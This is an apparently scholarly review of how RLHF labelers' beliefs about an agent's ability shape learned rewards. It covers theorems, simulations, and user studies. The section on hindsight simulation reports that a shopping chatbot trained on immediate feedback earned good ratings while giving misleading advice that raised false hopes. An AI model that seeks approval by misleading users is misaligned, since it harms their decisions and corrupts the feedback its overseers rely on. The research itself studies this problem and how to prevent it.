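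| Agent's actual noise | Best assumption for the labeler | Did the best assumption match? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four cases. If the labeler's assumption made no difference, and each of the four assumptions was equally likely to give the best result, the correct one would do so in at least three of the four cases about 5% of the time. The pattern is therefore encouraging but not decisive. Some of the intervals around the average returns also overlap, so a few rankings might change if someone repeated the simulation.

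For the two noisiest agents, with noise levels of 0.3 and 0.5, labels based on the agent's true limits produced higher returns than labels based on perfect behaviour. These results support the claim that labelers should not always imagine a perfect agent.

The exception is at a noise level of 0.1, where the average return was 3.11 when the labeler assumed a perfect agent but 1.47 when the labeler assumed the correct noise level. The gap is surprisingly large because an agent that acts randomly on a tenth of its steps is close to perfect, so one would expect the two assumptions to produce similar labels and returns.

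Chance is one possible explanation. Another is that contrastive preference learning works best with labels from someone who imagines a perfect agent, because Hejna and colleagues built the method on the regret model. Labels from someone who imagines a noisy agent depart from that model, even if the agent really is noisy. When the agent is nearly perfect, this mismatch could do more harm than the accurate belief does good, but an accurate belief would help more if the agent were very noisy. The simulation cannot confirm this explanation, but training the same agents with a method built for belief-based labels would test it.

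### Why a larger error need not do more harm

Returns in the simulation did not fall steadily as the gap between assumed and actual noise grew. This is consistent with the theorem, which only limits how bad the result can be. A wrong belief has no effect until it changes a label, and the harm then depends on how much that choice matters.

In a small example grid with invented numbers, a short route to the goal passes three cells next to a pit. At each cell, the agent makes a random move with probability ε, and each of the four directions is equally likely, so its chance of falling in from each of these three cells is ε/4. Reaching the goal by the short route is worth 8, falling into the pit is worth −10, and a detour is always worth 6.

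| Noise ε | Chance of falling | Value of the short route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8.00 | Short |
| 0.1 | 7.3% | 6.68 | Short |
| 0.3 | 20.9% | 4.25 | Detour |
| 0.5 | 33.0% | 2.06 | Detour |

When an agent's noise is 0.3, a labeler who assumes 0.1 recommends the short route, and the agent loses 1.75. A labeler who assumes 0.5 is wrong by the same amount but correctly recommends the detour, so the agent loses nothing. When the agent has no noise and the labeler assumes 0.5, the agent loses 2. When the true noise is 0.5 and the labeler assumes none, the agent loses 3.94, nearly twice as much for an error of the same size.

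The example also shows why the exception at 0.1 is puzzling. Labelers who assume a noise level of 0 recommend the same route as those who assume 0.1, so their agents would do equally well if the labels were noiseless. This would explain a tie, but a clear win for the less accurate assumption needs another cause, such as chance or the training method.

The simulation's low discount factor limits how much a belief about the distant future can matter. With γ = 0.7, a reward five steps away counts for 17% of its full value, and one ten steps away for less than 3%. The theorem's multiplier, 1/(1 − γ), is 3.3, compared with 10 for γ = 0.9. A mistaken belief could do more harm than it does on this grid in a task where the important consequences come late, such as a long drive.

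The simulated labeler could also be wrong in only one way, because it knew the map and the rewards, and a single number described its whole opinion of the agent. Human labelers might trust a car in traffic but distrust it when parking, or expect a particular mistake that the car never makes. A labeler who attributed the agent's random moves to slippery ground could also predict the same falls as one who blamed the agent. The results suggest that labelers need to predict the agent's failures correctly, but not that they need to attribute those failures to the agent.

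### No agent has trained on the human labels

Dandekar and colleagues did not train an agent on the labels from the driving study. They left training on human labels from start to finish to future work.

Hejna and colleagues did not study beliefs about ability, but they trained agents on sets of 100 or 500 human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots. On one hopping dataset, contrastive preference learning scored 109.1, compared with 88.6 for a method that first learned a reward function. On one walking dataset, it scored 48.3, compared with 71.6 for the other method. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking labels did not follow the regret model, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, labels that break a method's assumptions can make the trained agent worse.

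An experiment with human labels could also find that shifts in belief are too small to affect the agent. In the risky-or-safe problem, the trusting labeler chooses the risky clip 81% of the time and the doubtful one 33%. Suppose that many labelers of both kinds judge the same pair, and that the agent will win 60% of the time, so taking the risk is correct. If the developer trains the agent to follow the majority, the doubtful labelers do no harm until they give about 64% of the labels, when the majority switches to the safe action. With contrastive preference learning and τ = 1, every doubtful labeler who replaces a trusting one makes the agent a little less likely to take the risk. Showing the crash video to the same people could therefore harm the agent under one training method but not the other.

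## Can a learning algorithm separate what labelers want from what they believe?

Contrastive preference learning trains the agent's behaviour directly from labels, so a labeler's doubts about the agent affect how it learns to act. Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two functions to the same choices. A reward function r captures what the labeler wants, and a value function V captures what the labeler expects after a clip ends. A clip's score is its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards inside it plus V at its final state. The developer then trains the agent on r alone and discards V, along with any of the labeler's false beliefs that V reflects.

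### A wall that the labeler takes for a door

In Marklund and Van Roy's treasure grid, a labeler may wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid at the left edge reappears at the right edge. Suppose, with invented numbers, the grid is a row of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. The treasure in cell 6 is worth 10, each step costs 1, and the robot starts in cell 1. There is no discounting and α = 1. In the left clip the robot takes one step to cell 0, and in the right clip it takes two steps to cell 3.

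The mistaken labeler thinks cell 0 is one step from the treasure and so worth 9. Cell 3 is three steps away and worth 7. The left clip scores −1 + 9 = 8 and the right clip scores −2 + 7 = 5, so the labeler chooses the left clip 95% of the time. A labeler who knows about the wall thinks cell 0 is worth only 4 and chooses the left clip 12% of the time.

An algorithm that assumes the labeler has correct beliefs predicts a gap of 2 in favour of the right clip, but the labeler's choices imply a gap of 3 in favour of the left one. The algorithm can explain the difference with a one-off bonus of 5 for visiting the left end. An agent trained on that reward function walks to the left end for the bonus before heading for the treasure, which wastes two steps.

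Contrastive preference learning reproduces the labeler's mistake in the agent's behavior, though it doesn't infer a bonus. At the wall, the labeler scores a clip of the robot pushing left without moving at −1 + 9 = 8, and a clip of it stepping right at −1 + 8 = 7. The labeler therefore prefers the useless push 73% of the time. With τ = 1 and only these two actions, the agent learns to push left 73% of the time.

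An algorithm that fits both functions can explain the same labels with a penalty of 1 per step and a forecast for cell 0 that is 5 points too high. The agent then trains in the real grid on the step penalty and the treasure, and learns that walking right is the only way to reach the treasure. This takes more work than copying the labels, because the agent has to learn or already know how the real grid behaves.

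### Two axioms and a theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that a learning algorithm can separate what labelers want from what they believe if two axioms hold. The first is that each labeler's preferences fit some reward function. Given two endless futures, or two gambles over such futures, the labeler prefers the one with more expected reward in the long run.

Under the second axiom, the person imagines one way for events to continue after any clip, made up of a policy for the agent and dynamics for the world. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the future that begins with that clip and continues as imagined. The imagined continuation can be entirely false, as long as it settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts, so that the effects of any clip eventually wear off.

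The alignment theorem then guarantees that some pair of functions, r and V, reproduces all the person's preferences between clips, and that in any such pair, r ranks whole futures as the person would.

Comparing short clips with long ones shows why. The score includes a forecast only once, however long the clip is, while rewards keep adding up. Suppose the forecasts for any two cells differ by at most 5 points, and one loop through the grid earns 1 point more per lap than another. After 100 laps the scores differ by about 100 points, and the forecasts can account for at most 5 of those. In practice, labelers don't need to watch such long clips, because under the logistic rule how often they choose each clip also reveals the size of the gap.

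The continuation a labeler imagines depends on both the agent's policy and the environment's dynamics, so V combines the labeler's distrust of the driver with their fear of ice on the road. This matters to a developer who hopes to reuse V after upgrading the agent, but not to one who only needs the labeler's goals.

### What the comparisons have to show

A single comparison cannot identify both what labelers want and what they believe. The 95% preference in the treasure grid implies only a gap of 3, and either a bonus at the left end or a labeler's false forecast about the agent would explain that gap equally well.

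A pair of clips that end in the same state can separate the two explanations, because V cancels. Suppose that in one clip the robot steps to the left end and then walks to the treasure, and in the other it wastes two steps elsewhere on the way. Both clips take seven steps and end at the treasure, so a labeler who is only wrong about the wall scores both at 3 and is equally likely to choose either. A labeler who wants the robot to visit the left end, and values the visit at 5, chooses the first clip 99% of the time.

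The clips also have to contain the outcomes that people care about. In the cliff road example, neither clip shows a fall. The doubtful labeler's fear of one affects the choice only through the forecast, so an algorithm that discards V also discards the only evidence that falling is bad. The remaining reward function would penalize the time each road takes but not a fall, and an agent trained on it would take the cliff road however badly it drove. The alignment theorem avoids this problem by assuming preferences between all possible clips, including clips of the car going over the edge. A developer would have to find or simulate such clips.

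### Fifteen thousand comparisons for 25 cells

Marklund and Van Roy fit the functions r and V in the usual way, adjusting both until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the logistic rule. In a large task, r and V could be neural networks. Their test used a 5 × 5 grid, so they needed only a table of 50 numbers, with one reward and one value for each cell.

Two simulated labelers wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. Both believed the robot would make progress on 90% of its steps and stay put on the rest. But one knew the grid had walls, while the other believed the grid wrapped around and therefore put a high value on every corner. The clips showed three-step random walks.

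The algorithm recovered the shared reward function from either labeler's choices. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1. Contractors in the first deep RLHF experiments took three to five seconds per comparison. At that speed, labeling for a grid of 25 cells would take 12 to 21 hours. Those experiments trained simulated robots with hundreds or thousands of labels, but they used a neural network, which could generalise between similar states in a way that a table cannot.

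In that test, the researchers had removed all pairs of clips that ended in the same state, to make the problem harder. Learning was faster when they made all clips end in the same state. Multiplying one labeler's forecasts by 2, 4 and 8 slowed learning considerably with ordinary pairs, because strong forecasts outweigh the smaller differences in reward within a short clip. Fixing the end state therefore helped more as the forecasts grew.

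The test used each labeler's choices separately, but RLHF projects usually pool labels from many people, and a single V cannot represent labelers who disagree. If half the labelers in the treasure grid believe there is a wall and half don't, together they choose the left clip about 54% of the time, much like one labeler with only a slight preference. A developer could fit one shared r and a separate V for each person, but on the 5 × 5 grid, ten labelers would require 250 values in addition to the 25 rewards.

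### When a belief still ends up in the reward

Marklund and Van Roy also work out what happens when labelers follow one preference model and the algorithm assumes another. The table shows their results on whether the algorithm learns a reward function that matches the labeler's goals, given unlimited choices and an agent that knows the true dynamics.

| How labelers score clips | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes optimal advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
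|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Optimal advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model does at least as well as the others in every row. It handles labelers who ignore the future because V can be zero everywhere.

The third row is the worrying one because fitting V does not help there. A labeler who scores advantages judges an action by where they believe it leads. If they believe the grid wraps around, they will consider pushing left from cell 0 optimal, with an advantage of 0, even if the clip shows the robot standing still. They will give stepping right an advantage of −2. All three algorithms then learn to favour the push, and the agent stays at the wall permanently.

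Whether the method works therefore depends on whether people judge the outcomes they see or the decisions behind them. The delivery-game data don't settle this, but they do show that people subtract about half of the value of a clip's starting state. The bootstrapped return leaves out this subtraction, but that omission alone is less harmful. In a world without chance or discounting, the fitted reward for each step would gain about half of the change in the labeler's forecast over that step. Over a whole route, these additions sum to about half of the difference between the forecasts at the end and the start. Every route between the same two points therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best route to the treasure stays the same.

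Beliefs about danger during a clip are harder to remove. In the trial by Shaheen and colleagues, people who believed that the ground was slippery chose more cautious routes, even though every plan ended at the cookie. An algorithm that fits r and V to those choices can only account for the caution through r, so it would learn that people dislike edges. Pairs with a shared ending speed up learning the most, but they are also the pairs in which the algorithm can only fit this kind of belief as part of r.

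Marklund and Van Roy rely on clips that show outcomes as well as actions, whereas Elfie's plans showed only actions. A labeler who watches Elfie arrive safely might worry less about the edge, but the labeler in the cliff road example has seen the car succeed and is still doubtful.

### Inferring the labeler's picture of the robot

An algorithm can try to infer the labeler's beliefs about what each action does, instead of gathering all expectations into one forecast. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, do this with ratings. They describe a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot clean hardwood because it would slip and get stuck. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for skipping the living room, even though that was the right decision. They treat the robot's capabilities as part of its dynamics, so their method can also represent a mistaken belief about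 ability.

They assume that the person works out the best behaviour for the robot as they understand it, then rates the actual behaviour by how well it matches:

expected rating = highest rating × (π̃(a₁|s₁) × … × π̃(a_n|s_n))^(1/n),

where π̃ is the policy the person would expect from the robot, with some allowance for error. For example, if the person gives the robot's two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average in the formula is 0.6, and on a scale up to 5 the expected rating is 3. The algorithm searches for the reward function and the believed dynamics that together best explain all the ratings.

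In simulations on a 7 × 7 grid, the person either believed that the up and down controls were swapped or had all four directions mixed up. The table shows how far the learned reward function was from the true one, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Up and down swapped | All directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| Infers reward and beliefs | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| Same method, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 |
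| Standard method for learning from demonstrations | 23.32 | 28.02 |

When the controls seemed swapped, both methods that assumed correct beliefs learned roughly the opposite of what the person wanted. Someone who wants the robot at the top of the grid and thinks the controls are swapped expects it to press "down", and so does someone who wants it at the bottom and understands the controls. Only finer details distinguish the two people, such as how strongly each expects the move at various distances from the goal, so the result relies heavily on the assumed rating formula.

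Gong and Zhang also had people rate a robot fetching coffee, with some shown a humanoid and others a robot on wheels. Before seeing the robot do anything, people thought the humanoid more likely to spill coffee while holding an umbrella (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale, p = 0.047), although the researchers had set it up to spill less. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027). The method recovered the direction of both differences from the ratings alone, while the version that assumed people's beliefs were correct got the difference in preference backwards.

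That is encouraging, but each group had only 12 valid participants, and random guessing would get both directions right a quarter of the time. The robot's appearance also changed both what people wanted and what they believed. This makes the study a realistic test, but it means the goal was not held fixed in any group.

Reddy and colleagues use an easier method. They learn a person's beliefs about the controls from tasks whose goal is already known, then use those beliefs to interpret the person's behaviour when the goal is unknown. In their simulations, a standard method could not learn the right rewards from users with mistaken beliefs, and adding the learned beliefs fixed this. Developers could do something similar by first having labelers compare clips from a game with published points, as long as the labelers' beliefs carry over to the real task.

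### Modelling what evaluators think they saw

Lang and Forré model a person's beliefs about the behaviour itself. They describe each stretch of behaviour by a list of features, such as "the hand grasps the ball". They assume that a person scores the behaviour by multiplying how strongly each feature is present by a weight for its worth, then adding up the results. An evaluator applies the same weights to the features they believe are present. An algorithm that knows those beliefs can attribute a high score to the grasp the evaluator imagined, instead of to the hand that was actually hovering in front of the ball.

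An algorithm that knows what evaluators believe can't always work out what they want. Suppose the only features are "hand near the ball" and "ball grasped", and the camera angle makes evaluators believe the ball is grasped whenever the hand is near it. They give such videos 10 points and all others 0. The algorithm learns that the two features are worth 10 points together, but not how the points divide between them. A video from the side, in which evaluators can see that the hand is near the ball but empty, would show how they divide. If evaluators give it 0 points, the grasp must be worth all 10.

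Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the remaining ambiguity disappears. This is guaranteed if one can build the features of every possible behaviour by adding and subtracting the features that evaluators believe they see in the available observations. In the example, the side view supplies the missing combination.

Their framework covers unseen parts of a behaviour, so it could in principle cover a cut-off clip, where the unseen part is the future. The labeler's belief about the agent's capability would then be a belief about a feature such as "the car falls". But the algorithm would need a quite precise estimate of that belief. If the labeler in the cliff road example expects a 5% chance of a fall and the algorithm's estimate of that belief is 2%, it has to account for the difference by wrongly attributing to the labeler a dislike of edges equal to 3.24.

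Since nobody has an exact list of what evaluators think and notice, Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A substitute model is good enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of goals and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they do not test this.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports simulations in which people demonstrated a task while underestimating how often the agent would move in an unintended direction. The error in the inferred reward was small when the assumed model of the person predicted nearly the same behaviour as the true model. A rough estimate of a labeler's beliefs may therefore be enough if it predicts nearly the same choices as their actual beliefs would, though these simulations used demonstrations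 rather than comparisons.

### What has to be assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not determine both a person's goals and their errors, and their theorem applies to all of these methods. Any behaviour fits perfectly with the explanation that the person has no goals and simply acts this way. Without further assumptions, whatever an agent does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the agent's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

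Each method above escapes this result by assuming something about the labeler that the data cannot prove:

| Method | What it infers | What it must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Marklund and Van Roy | Rewards and one forecast per state | People score clips by bootstrapped return, choose by the logistic rule and don't change their forecasts |
| Gong and Zhang | Rewards and believed effects of actions | The rating formula, the size of rating errors, the relevant features and a starting guess about beliefs |
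| Lang and Forré | The worth of each feature | Which features matter and what evaluators believe about them in each observation |

Gong and Zhang reply that the impossibility result applies when the person's way of reasoning is itself unknown. If we fix how people turn goals and beliefs into ratings, an algorithm can no longer explain every rating by changing the assumed reasoning. They concede that several combinations of goals and beliefs may still fit the same ratings. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn the person's biases along with the reward, which brings back more of the original difficulty.

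Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. Researchers can't tell from the labels alone whether people always choose the clip they like less. But the bootstrapped model predicts that changing people's trust in the agent will not affect comparisons between clips with the same ending, and researchers could test that by repeating the driving study with such pairs.

### Recording which policy produced each clip

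A developer usually knows which version of the agent produced each clip, but the labeler may not. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) use this information in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*. They point out that contrastive preference learning treats every clip as if a perfect agent had produced it. As a result, when clips come from both good and bad agents, preferences can seem contradictory, and the algorithm may attribute a difference in skill to chance in the environment.

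Their score for each step is

Q^π(s, a) − V*(s),

where π is the policy that produced the clip and V* is the value under perfect behaviour. In the risky-or-safe problem, suppose two clips show the same risky action, one by an agent that wins 90% of the time and one by an agent that wins 30% of the time. The action is worth 0.72 for the first agent and −0.36 for the second. With α = 2, the model predicts that people choose the better agent's clip 90% of the time, even if the clips look identical. A labeler in the belief-based model who imagines one policy for both clips would be equally likely to choose either.

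If both clips come from the same policy and start in the same state, V* cancels, and the prediction matches that of a belief-based labeler who imagines exactly that policy. The method can therefore handle labels from people who judge the agent by its current ability, even when the meaning of those labels changes as the agent improves.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. Some datasets came from a single source, and others mixed agents with success rates of 20% and 50%. The method beat contrastive preference learning in 22 of 24 combinations of task and dataset, by an average of about 19 percentage points on the single-source data and 25 on the mixed data. It had the highest success rate of all four methods in only 14 of the 24, although they report that it consistently outperformed other methods. A method that first learns a reward function did better on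 several tasks, such as opening a door.

When the source of a clip is unknown, Cho and colleagues assume it came from a policy that always takes the actions shown. This assumption did little harm on the single-source data but much more on the mixed data, so records of each clip's source are most useful when clips come from agents of different ability.

A program, rather than people, labeled these clips using estimated regret, which the method also assumes labelers use. The results therefore show how much the records help if labelers judge clips this way. *SP3O* (2026) also tracks which policy produced its clips, but uses this information for a statistical correction. It estimates differences in return from repeated judgements of each pair, then reweights the data to account for the difference between that policy and the one in training.

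Human labelers respond to the agent they think they are watching, which may not be the one in the developer's records. If a labeler mistakes a clip of the 30% agent for one of the 90% agent, they value the risky action at 0.72, while an algorithm that uses the record calculates a value of −0.36. The algorithm would have to attribute the difference of 1.08 to a taste for risk. To avoid this with human labels, a developer would need to record both which policy produced the clip and what each labeler believed about the agent.

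## Can labelers be given accurate beliefs before they label?

To separate labelers' wishes from their beliefs after labeling, a developer must make assumptions that the developer cannot confirm from the labels. The developer could rely less on those assumptions by correcting labelers' beliefs before the labelers compare any clips. Dandekar and colleagues recommend two ways to do this.

One way to give labelers accurate beliefs is to tell them what the developer already knows about the agent's limits, such as gaps in its training data or a car's unusually limited turning radius. In Shaheen and colleagues' trial, a short message about slippery ground changed the routes people chose, which suggests that telling people can be enough. But labelers have to be able to use the information. On the cliff road, the better choice depends on whether the chance of a fall is above or below 1.9%. Few people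 could work that out from a turning radius, but most could use a statement that the car fell on 5 of its last 100 drives along the cliff.

The other recommendation is to alternate labeling with demonstrations. Labelers watch the current agent, label a batch of clips, and watch the agent again after it has trained on their labels. The only step this adds to the usual procedure is running the current policy and recording it. It may also show labelers how their choices affect the agent. The driving study supports the idea that a video can shift preferences, but each group saw only one video, so the study did not test repeated demonstrations.

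### The agent that nobody has seen yet

Labelers need to know how well the agent will act after training, but a recording shows how well it acts now. Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that performance after training is hard to reason about. They reply that the policy at any stage is informative about the agent's current capabilities, which is true, but these can be well below its later ones. Many agents also take some random actions during training to explore, which makes them look less capable than they are.

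In the risky-or-safe problem, suppose the agent wins 30% of the time now but could learn to win 60% of the time, which makes the risky clip the right choice. Labelers who have watched the agent and expect no improvement will mostly choose the safe clip, while those who have seen nothing and imagine a perfect agent will mostly choose the risky one. In this case, accurately showing labelers what the agent can do now makes their labels worse.

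Labelers' mistaken beliefs about the agent's abilities can also persist because of the labels they give. If the agent learns from these labels to play safe, it stops entering the risky state and gets no practice there. The next recording then shows an agent that always plays safe, which gives labelers no reason to change their minds.

Changing the order of the comparisons might prevent this. The developer could first collect labels on clips that begin in the risky state and end in a win or a loss, since trust in the agent does not affect those labels. Once the agent has learned to win, labelers could watch it again and then compare the risky action with the safe one. The developer would need to know which later skills a choice depends on, and Dandekar and colleagues did not test this approach. A simpler option is to show labelers how quickly earlier versions of the agent improved, but they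 would still have to guess how long the improvement will last.

### Three attempts to change how people compare clips

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get labelers to follow the preference model that the learning algorithm assumes. They ran three studies with the delivery game, in which a van gains and loses points on its way to a destination. Each study had a control group, a group steered towards partial return and a group steered towards regret.

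- In the display study, the interface showed people either the points each clip had earned or the points it had lost compared with the best route. Nobody told them to use these numbers. The groups had 39 people for partial return, 43 for regret and 42 for control.
- In the training study, 10 people per group learned to calculate the relevant number and practised on 12 pairs with feedback. They then labeled 50 new pairs. The question also named the number they had learned, so the study tested training and wording together.
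- In the question study, 9 people per group received no special training. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people chose the clip with the better score under the target model. For the last column, the researchers split the labels into training sets, fitted a reward function to each, and counted how often these functions led to near-optimal driving.

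| Study | Target model | Match in control group | Match in steered group | Learned reward compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

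Displays and training changed people's choices significantly for both models, while the question did so only for partial return. However, the statistical tests compared labels rather than people, so they greatly overstate the evidence from the smaller studies, which had only 9 or 10 people per group. The comprehension and attention checks also removed 9 of 19 people from the training study's control group but only 1 of 11 from its regret group, so the people who remained in each group may have differed in more than their training.

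Training people to follow partial return made their choices fit the model but did not produce a good reward function, because the clips lacked information the algorithm needed. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change the difference in partial return between any two clips, so the algorithm cannot learn the penalty for each step. The results improved when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 computer-labeled pairs in which one clip reached the destination early.

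Two follow-up studies, with 10 people per group, found further limits. In one, people trained on the delivery game and then labeled clips from a game about a spaceship. Training towards partial return carried over, raising the match from 60.0% to 86.3%, but training towards regret did not (72.9% for the control group and 72.6% after training). People in the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculations had tired them. The other follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, but it moved their choices significantly towards judging the decision.

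### What would carry over to beliefs about ability?

These studies changed how people scored a clip, but not what they believed the van could do. A labeler can follow the belief-based model exactly and still be wrong about the agent's abilities.

Training labelers to judge by regret could even do harm, because it teaches them to calculate the best final score still possible, which assumes perfect driving from then on. That assumption is a problem on the cliff road if the car will still sometimes fall after its own training. The delivery game could not reveal this problem because its van could be driven perfectly.

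Training labelers to judge by partial return removes the need for a belief about the agent, since it tells them to ignore what the van might earn later. People seem to find this rule less natural than regret. On a seven-point scale, they rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret. On the cliff road, where neither clip shows a fall, partial-return labels would contain information only about time.

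Showing labelers information seems the most promising of these methods for correcting their beliefs about the agent's ability. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat their display as a proof of concept, because it requires the true reward function, which developers don't have. A display about ability wouldn't need that function, because the developer could run the agent many times from the end of each clip and report how often it arrived and how often it fell. This requires a simulator or some other safe way to restart the agent from a chosen point.

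Changing the question takes less work than correcting labelers' beliefs. For example, a developer could ask which clip a car should learn from, given how well it is likely to drive. This would encourage labelers to use their beliefs, but it wouldn't make those beliefs more accurate. Dandekar and colleagues had already told participants in all three groups that their preferences would help improve the car.

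### Showing labelers what happens next

A developer could also avoid relying on labelers' forecasts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences of an AI system's behaviour and show them to evaluators before asking for feedback, a method they call hindsight simulation. They worry that feedback based on a forecast can reward a system for making people too optimistic. A simulation can also be wrong, but if it runs independently of what the system told the person, the system isn't rewarded for raising false hopes.

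They tested this with shopping chatbots. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must ask the chatbot which products have it. The researchers trained one chatbot on feedback given right after the conversation and another on feedback given after a simulated purchase showed whether the product had the feature. A language model gave the feedback in both cases.

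The study then had 200 participants test the finished chatbots in 10 shopping scenarios, with 10 people per chatbot in each scenario. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. After that, buyers could keep the product or return it. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

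| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before people learned the outcome, their ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots, although one gave much worse advice. The result is strong for these scenarios, but it depends on a small set of conversations because the researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance.

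The study also does not show what effect training a chatbot on people's own hindsight labels would have. To check the language model's feedback, Liang and colleagues compared it with the majority choice of 30 people in each of 10 scenarios, and it matched every time. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all 10 about 5% of the time.

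An evaluator who sees only the outcome of the chosen option can still miss a better alternative. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight said a $950 model was the only suitable one, although another suitable model cost $770. The $950 model met the customer's requirement, so the outcome of buying it didn't reveal the cheaper option.

The length of the simulation matters too. If rewards at each step vary by at most R, Liang and colleagues show that leaving out everything after N simulated steps can change the gap between two options by at most

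γ^(N+1) R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 when N = 0, about 1.1 when N = 20 and about 0.1 when N = 43. Labelers therefore have little left to predict when simulations are long.

Applying the method to a car raises a problem that the shopping task largely avoids. In the shopping task, only the customer acts after the chatbot conversation ends. A car has to keep driving after the clip ends, so the developer must choose which policy drives it in the simulation. If the developer chooses the current policy, labelers will judge the car by its current ability. The developer's choice replaces each labeler's own assumption about the car's ability, and the developer can at least record that choice and apply it to every label.

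A single simulated outcome can also mislead labelers when the outcome depends on chance. If the car falls on 5% of its drives along the cliff, 95% of simulations end safely. Labelers who judge only the outcome they see then choose the cliff road about 84% of the time, compared with 3% for labelers who know the risk. An algorithm that attaches these labels to the original clips would learn to take the cliff road. To avoid this, the algorithm would have to learn from the simulated outcomes as well, or labelers would have to see how often each outcome occurs.

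### Do summaries help people predict an agent?

Labelers cannot watch everything an agent does, so someone must choose what to show them. Researchers in policy summarization study how to select a few examples that convey an agent's overall behaviour. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) cites earlier experiments in which such summaries helped people assess agents' capabilities and anticipate their actions. This supports the idea that demonstrations can make people's beliefs about an agent more accurate.

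Which examples work best depends on how viewers generalise. Someone who sees a car slow down near a cliff might infer that it values safety and expect it to slow down on an icy bridge too, while someone else might only expect it to slow down near other cliffs. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* found that the policy could be reconstructed more accurately from a summary when the method of choosing examples matched the method of generalising from them. A video that gives one labeler accurate beliefs about the agent could therefore mislead another.

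Typical behaviour can mislead as well. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how agents coordinate better with a new kind of summary than with a baseline that highlighted each agent's most likely sequence of tasks. The paper notes that these separate sequences may not match what the agents are most likely to do together. A driving video that showed a car's most likely behaviour at each bend could have a similar flaw. If the car gets past each of five bends safely 90% of the time, the video would show it staying on the road throughout, yet it completes only 59% of its drives.

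A developer can check whether a summary has worked. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gave participants a summary and short videos of three agents, one that pursued the goal, one that was short-sighted and one that acted at random, and asked them to pick the agent the summary described. A similar test before labeling would show whether labelers can recognise the agent they are about to train, which is more informative than asking whether they found the summary helpful. It would not show whether they then give better labels.

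### Who chooses the demonstrations?

A developer who can correct labelers' beliefs can also distort them. Suppose a company wants its car to drive fast and shows labelers ten successful drives along the cliff and none of its falls. The videos are all real, but labelers who conclude that the car never falls will usually choose the cliff road. The driving study is evidence of this danger as much as of the benefits of demonstrations, because the researchers changed people's preferences by choosing which video each group saw.

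Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibrating labelers' beliefs from manipulating them by whether the demonstrations represent what the agent does. They recommend using a representative sample of the current policy's behavior, without filtering out failures. They argue that a misleading selection undermines the labelers' autonomy and the reliability of the reward signal.

This rule forbids the company's selection, but it also conflicts with some of the best ways to teach people about an agent. A method in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) favors demonstrations that would most correct the viewer's current belief about the agent's reward. The same paper describes older methods that choose moments where the best and worst actions differ most in value, which would show the car at the cliff edge and skip the empty motorway. Both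 approaches depart from representative sampling to inform people, but a dishonest developer could use similar techniques to deceive them.

### When failures are rare

Representative sampling also works badly when failures are rare and severe. Suppose the car falls on 5% of its drives along the cliff, and each labeler watches ten randomly chosen drives. About 60% of labelers will see no falls. If labelers assume the car always falls as often as it did in the drives they watched, those 60% will think it never falls and choose the cliff road 88% of the time. The others will think it falls on at least 10% of its drives and will almost never choose the cliff road. About 53% of the labels will therefore favour the cliff road, even though the long road is better and nobody has manipulated the labelers.

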